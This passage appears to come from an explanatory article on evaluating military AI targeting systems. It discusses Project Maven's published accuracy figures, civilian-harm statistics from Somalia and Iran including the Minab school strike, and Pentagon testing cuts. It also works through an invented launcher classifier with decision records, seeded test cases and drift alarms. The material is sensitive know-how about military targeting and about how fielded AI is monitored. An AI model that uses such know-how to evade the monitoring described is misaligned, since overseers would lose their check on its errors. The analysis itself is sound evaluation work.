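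The trial's two years were too short to show whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. It tested one version of one product in one country's programme. The 44% saving can't apply to a hospital where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to remove. Epocrates suggests that single reading with AI may be an alternative to double reading, but the trial kept double reading for the examinations that AI selected for it. Gommers and colleagues conclude more cautiously that hospitals may consider using AI-supported screening, which seems right.

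Military evaluators could copy the main idea by randomising the whole way of working and then counting the failures that come to light later. For the invented launcher classifier, the equivalent of an interval cancer is a launcher that fires after the satellite has photographed it and the unit has missed it. This count doesn't depend on the analysts' own opinion of how well they searched.

### The 60% and 84% figures for Maven

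The best-known public figures for a military system fall far short of this. The 60% for Project Maven and 84% for human analysts, mentioned at the start, come from a Bloomberg article of February 2024, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*. Nordot, relaying Bloomberg, describes the task more narrowly as identifying a tank. Soldiers were correct 84% of the time in various kinds of imagery, while Maven was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow.

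The test compared soldiers with software at recognising tanks, each working alone, so its results are weak evidence of how well soldiers would do with Maven. The soldiers alone identified 84% of the tanks. If they kept all their own identifications and added every correct one of Maven's, their score would depend on which tanks Maven recognised: 84% if it recognised only those they had already identified, about 94% if the two made mistakes independently, and 100% if it recognised every tank they missed. If they trusted Maven too much, they could score below 84%.

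OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise that included operators. Software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers at Fort Liberty in North Carolina confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the connections worked, but a test on one tank can't show how often the team would be right against an enemy who hides.

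Earlier versions of Maven seem to have been much worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. All these figures are too old to describe the current system, and no newer public test has replaced them.

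Correctly detecting an object also doesn't establish that it is a lawful target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. No published investigation attributes the attack to an error by Maven. A test of vehicle detection would have counted the detection as a true positive regardless of who was in the vehicle.

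### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* also attempts something that the Pentagon has not published, a comparison of civilian harm before and after the software arrived. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Manson dates Maven's arrival there to December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts for the two years on either side:

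| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the rise in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period, and the actual rise was 54. The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. If we read the third row as 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, and the risk had stayed the same, a gap that large would still arise by chance more than one time in four.

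Other things also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. Most of that increase came before Maven could have had much influence.

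The civilian death counts are disputed. In 2019, US Africa Command responded to an Amnesty report by saying that none of its air strikes had caused any civilian casualties, according to Hiiraan Online. It has since accepted six civilian deaths, while Airwars estimates up to 170, as Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* reports from a Guardian investigation. The choice of source therefore changes the death toll more than Maven plausibly could. This choice matters less for the comparison over time, provided that Airwars was equally likely to hear of a death in both periods.

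Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in the article. Palantir, which runs Maven's main software, told Airwars and the news site The Intercept that its technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi (2026) replies in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair on the public record, which also contains no good evidence that Maven increased harm.

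A better comparison would be between strikes with Maven and strikes without it in the same months and under the same rules. That requires a record of which strikes used it. In reply to a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, a spokesperson claimed that the American military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific air strikes (Airwars, 2026). If that is true, the Pentagon couldn't make the comparison even in secret. The military could easily fix this by adding one field to the strike log.

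### Speed and volume in Iran

Officials and suppliers have instead pointed to Maven's speed. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that the administration claimed 11,000 targets by the war's 32nd day. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

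Democracy Now! also quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done equivalent work on twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, these figures mean 1,300 to 2,600 times less work per target. Such a large gap suggests that the second figure leaves out much of other people's work, such as collecting and checking the intelligence. He also said that the software makes service members "50 times more productive than the adversary", but the quoted remarks include no figure for the adversary's productivity.

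*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the system can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour. It bases this on features such as the option to check labels assigned by AI. But people under pressure may not check them, so a trial has to measure decisions at the pace of a real campaign.

Targets per day measures how much a force does, not how far it gets towards its aim. Suppose one headquarters strikes 20 targets a day and identifies 95% of them correctly, while another strikes 100 and identifies 85% correctly. The second hits 85 correct targets instead of 19, but also 15 wrong ones instead of one. Its figure is five times as high, but nobody can tell from it whether the extra strikes hit anything important, whether the enemy then launched fewer missiles, or who was in the 15 buildings hit by mistake. The figure can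 also rise because the force has run out of important targets and moved on to minor ones. A measure of effectiveness would be the fall in enemy launches, reported with the civilian harm.

More targets with the same staff also means less time for each. In earlier wars, staff could spend hours preparing target lists. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes before the attack on Iran. Saving this time is valuable if staff had spent it typing, but it is dangerous if they had been using it to notice errors.

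On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry and says the incident is still under investigation. Officials involved in it told reporters anonymously that the causes included outdated intelligence, the rush to finalise targets, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and overreliance on AI.

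None of this establishes that AI made an error. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. A commentary in Lawfare blames a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

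If the officials are right, the staff relied on a check that Palantir says it was never responsible for. A test of how well Maven recognises vehicles could not have revealed this reliance, even with perfect labels and thousands of images. A mission trial could, if the evaluators put outdated records into the target database, such as one that lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be, and counted how many the crews caught with and without the system. They should run the trial at the daily number of targets commanders intend to demand, because a crew that catches every outdated record at 50 targets a day may catch very few at 1,000.

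## Deciding whether to field it and watching it afterwards

By the end of testing, evaluators may have a confusion matrix, results for each kind of weather, several attack results and a mission trial. To make these useful to a commander, they should list the claims his decision depends on, such as "the analysts can keep up with the alerts", with the evidence for each claim, the conditions that evidence covers and what remains untested. If the list doesn't mention forest, he may assume the system had no trouble there.

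### Four possible decisions

The commander can field the system, field it within stated limits, ask for more testing or reject it.

Fielding the system without limits makes sense only if it has met every requirement in all the conditions the unit expects. If it has met them only in some conditions, the decision-maker can restrict it to those, provided that operators can tell when they are outside them. Operators can follow a rule against using it in snow because they can check the weather, but they can't follow a rule against using it on disguised launchers because they don't know where those are until someone has found them.

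More testing is worthwhile if the result could change the decision and the burden of testing is smaller than the harm a wrong decision would do. The invented mission trial, with eight crews, didn't show that the unit meets the commander's target. If the average and the spread between crews stayed the same, showing that it does would take more than 50 crews. Few commanders can spare that many, so he will probably have to decide without that proof.

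Rejecting the system is right when it does no better than the unit's current method, or when it has a serious fault that no workable limit on its use would contain. The decision should name the version and the mission, since a later version might pass.

### Why one weighted total is risky

A buyer who has to compare several systems may want to combine all the results into one score. Suppose two invented systems get these marks out of 100, with equal weights:

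| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Finding launchers | 95 | 75 |
| Avoiding false alarms on empty ground | 90 | 75 |
| Speed | 95 | 75 |
| Ease of use | 90 | 75 |
| Telling launchers from ambulances | 10 | 75 |
| Average | 76 | 75 |

System X wins by a point, although it mistakes most ambulances for launchers. Equal weights mean that ten extra points for speed make up for ten fewer on ambulances, which no commander would knowingly accept. It is safer to set a minimum for each essential requirement, reject any system that falls below one, and use weights only to choose among the rest. An untested requirement should count as unmet, because if the buyer left it out of the average, a supplier could raise its score by avoiding the hardest test.

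### A decision record for the launcher classifier

The invented record below covers the classifier at its stricter threshold. The evaluators tested it on 200 launchers at separate sites, 180 in clear weather and 20 in snow, and on another 60 under patterned nets.

| Invented decision record | |
|---|---|
| System | Launcher classifier, version 4, stricter threshold |
| Use | Directs analysts to satellite tiles; analysts also keep searching as they do now |
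| Decision | Field within limits for six months, then decide again |
| Limits | Clear weather over desert; satellite no more than 30 degrees from vertical; no strike based on an alert without a second source |
| Suspend if | The classifier finds fewer than 15 of the month's 30 mock launchers, or alerts exceed 300 a day for three days |
| Authority to suspend | The duty commander, without asking the supplier |

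| Claim | Evidence | Conditions covered | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 83% of launchers | Not met: 135 of 180 (75%, interval 68–81%) | Clear weather, desert | Forest |
| Works in snow | Not met: 5 of 20 (25%, interval 11–47%) | Light snow | Deep or melting snow |
| Finds disguised launchers | Not met: 6 of 60 (10%, interval 5–20%) | One pattern of net | Other patterns, paint |
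| Analysts can check every alert | Met: about 170 alerts a day, limit 300 | Clear weather, one region | Large numbers of decoys |
| Crews reach more launchers | Met: 5.5 out of ten with it, 4.0 without | Eight crews, clear weather | Months of routine use |
| Crews avoid civilian sites | Unproven: no hits in eight missions, but the risk could be as high as 31% | Mock sites | Crowded towns |

The classifier falls short of the commander's 83% requirement even in clear weather. He can still justify fielding it, because he derived that figure by assuming the unit would find launchers only through the classifier. In the trial, the analysts also searched for launchers themselves, and crews reached more launchers with the system than without it. This justification no longer holds if the analysts stop searching, so the permitted use requires them to continue.

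Somebody could fairly object that he moved the pass mark after seeing the result. The record at least makes the change visible, and the six-month limit means he has to defend it again.

### Estimating what the classifier misses

Once the system is in use, analysts' checks on its alerts show its precision but not its recall, because the analysts never see the launchers it misses.

Randomly checking unflagged tiles is a slow way to find missed launchers. At the looser threshold, finding three would be expected to take about 30,000 checks, or 1,000 hours. At the stricter threshold, it would take about 10,000 checks, because 30 missed launchers are among the 99,830 unflagged tiles. Even then, three launchers would give only a rough estimate of recall, with an interval from about 44% to 92%.

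Sampling by score finds missed launchers much faster. Of the 30 missed launchers, 20 are among the 919 tiles that score between the two thresholds. The analysts can check 300 tiles a day, and the alerts take up 170, which leaves 130. If they check 100 random tiles from the 919, they should find about two of them a day. To estimate the total, they count each one they find as 9.19 launchers, because they checked one tile in 9.19.

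They can spend the other 30 checks on tiles with lower scores, but these checks reveal very little. Even if they find no launchers in 3,000 checks over 100 days, those tiles could still contain almost 100 launchers a day. Launchers with an effective new disguise would be among these lower-scoring tiles.

Seeded test cases help because the evaluators know the right answer. Suppose they park 30 mock launchers in a month and the classifier finds 21. The estimated recall is 70%, with an interval of 52% to 83%, which is narrower than the interval from 10,000 random checks. If the analysts don't know about the mock launchers, the exercise tests the analysts too, but an officer who knows the locations must stop reports of the mock launchers before anyone acts on them.

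Under the suspension rule in the record, the classifier is suspended if it finds fewer than 15 of these 30 cases in a month. That would happen in less than 1% of months if recall were still 70%, but in about four months out of five if recall had fallen to 40%. However, the unit has to park its mock launchers on ground it controls, which may look different from the enemy's, and it can copy only the disguises it knows about.

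Who does the checking matters as much as how many checks are done. An analyst who has just accepted an alert is a poor judge of whether it was right, so a second team should label a mixture of flagged and unflagged tiles without seeing the classifier's answers. The test organisation, not the supplier, should choose where the mock launchers go.

### Drift alarms

Software can compare each day's images and scores with those from the test and warn when they differ. The simplest way to detect drift is to count alerts. If alerts were independent, a daily count averaging 170 would typically vary by about 13, so a jump to 300 would deserve immediate attention. But real alerts cluster, because one row of fuel trucks can cause many of them. The unit should therefore set the alarm threshold from the variation it has seen in practice.

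A fall in recall is harder to notice. Suppose a new disguise hides half of the 70 launchers that the classifier used to find. Alerts fall only from 170 to 135, because most of them were false. The number of confirmed launchers halves, which is a clearer sign, but that would also happen if half of the launchers had left. Finding as many mock launchers as before wouldn't show that the real ones had left, since the mock ones don't have the new disguise. The unit would need outside evidence, such as rockets fired from places that the satellite had just photographed.

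In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria for when a system needs new operational tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or surroundings. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift promptly and must support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. A unit can return to an earlier version only if it has kept that version in working order.

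### When an update needs a new test

A sensible minimum for the launcher classifier would be:

| Change | New test |
|---|---|
| Different threshold | Recalculate the results from stored test scores; repeat the operator trial if the number of alerts changes much |
| Conversion to different hardware | Run both versions on the same tiles and investigate every difference |
| Retrained model | New independent test, with a case-by-case comparison with the old version |
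| New sensor or region | Newly labelled images from that sensor or region |
| New display or fewer analysts | New operator trial |

The case-by-case comparison matters because a new version can have a better total but do worse in some conditions. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 launchers and the new one finds 91. If the new version finds nine more in the desert but eight fewer in the forest, a unit that works in the forest should keep the old one.

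### The Pentagon's case for speed

Manual 5000.101 would cover the launcher classifier, which learned from labelled images. It does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The Department of Defense promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

The Department of War (2026) has since told its Chief Digital and AI Office to have the latest frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, in use within 30 days of their public release. The ability to meet this deadline is to be a primary criterion for buying models. Frontier models are mostly generative, so the department is hurrying most to field systems that its manual on testing AI does not cover.

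Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants operators to try new systems in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Part of this is persuasive. If crews reach 1.5 more launchers out of ten with the invented classifier, they will reach fewer launchers during each month that further testing delays it, and some faults appear only in use. But quick feedback mostly reveals faults that operators can see. They can report false alarms on the first day, but they can't report missed launchers that nobody found.

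Hegseth had already reduced the office that oversees operational testing. His May 2025 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. According to the memo, these functions slowed efforts to get the best systems to troops, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. He limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within a week, though the office could ask for some of that support back after 60 days.

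The Pentagon's testing office had 94 staff before the cut, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Other counts differ, but GAO reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The staff cuts may not fully explain why programmes were removed from the office's oversight, as GAO mentions several factors.

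Critics writing in War on the Rocks agree that many of the barriers to adopting AI were overdue for removal, but argue that waiving rules doesn't create the staff, computing power and independent benchmarks needed to test models that change every few months. The Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks instead. The critics also expect hurried testing to slow adoption, because operators avoid systems they don't trust. They point out that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

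GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies and concluded that involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly could speed up weapons programmes, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The critics seem right that capacity is the main problem. A 30-day target could leave time for a useful test if sealed test cases, scoring software and trained testers were ready before the model arrived. Preparing them after it arrives leaves almost no time for one.

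### What project officials told GAO

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 suggests that monitoring is uncertain too. It surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials from three of the 10 said they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Officials from six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

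Some of the projects were at an early stage, and officials who answered "don't know" did not rule out monitoring. GAO also selected the projects, so three in ten may not be typical of the other 290 or more. But monitoring is much easier to arrange before fielding, while the unit can still require the software to store scores for tiles that set off no alert. An official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen has probably not arranged it.

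The division that helps projects follow the department's principles for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and to give its coordinating council a charter. GAO said in the KJZZ article that the department had done neither as of 22 October.

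### Rules on accuracy claims

Civilian suppliers can face legal action over their accuracy figures. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that the model behind it had been trained or tuned only for academic writing.

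If half of the test texts were written by people, guessing would score 50%. The 98% figure might have been accurate for academic texts, in which case the mistake was applying it to everything else. A teacher would also need to know the false positive rate, because each false positive could mean accusing an honest student.

Workado settled the case. The FTC says the final order bars the company from advertising its detectors' accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence".

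Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, with protection against threats such as poisoned data and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum percentage, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring performance.

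These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and policing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. A buyer should still ask for the threshold, the prevalence and the test conditions, because the invented classifier's 94.5% accuracy would look excellent in the instructions without them.

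The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a commander who wants the same information about a launcher classifier has to get it through the contract. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that defence contracts require suppliers to share their design and engineering methods and identify which parts of a system use AI. The launcher classifier's contract should also require notice of every update, so that the unit knows when to retest.
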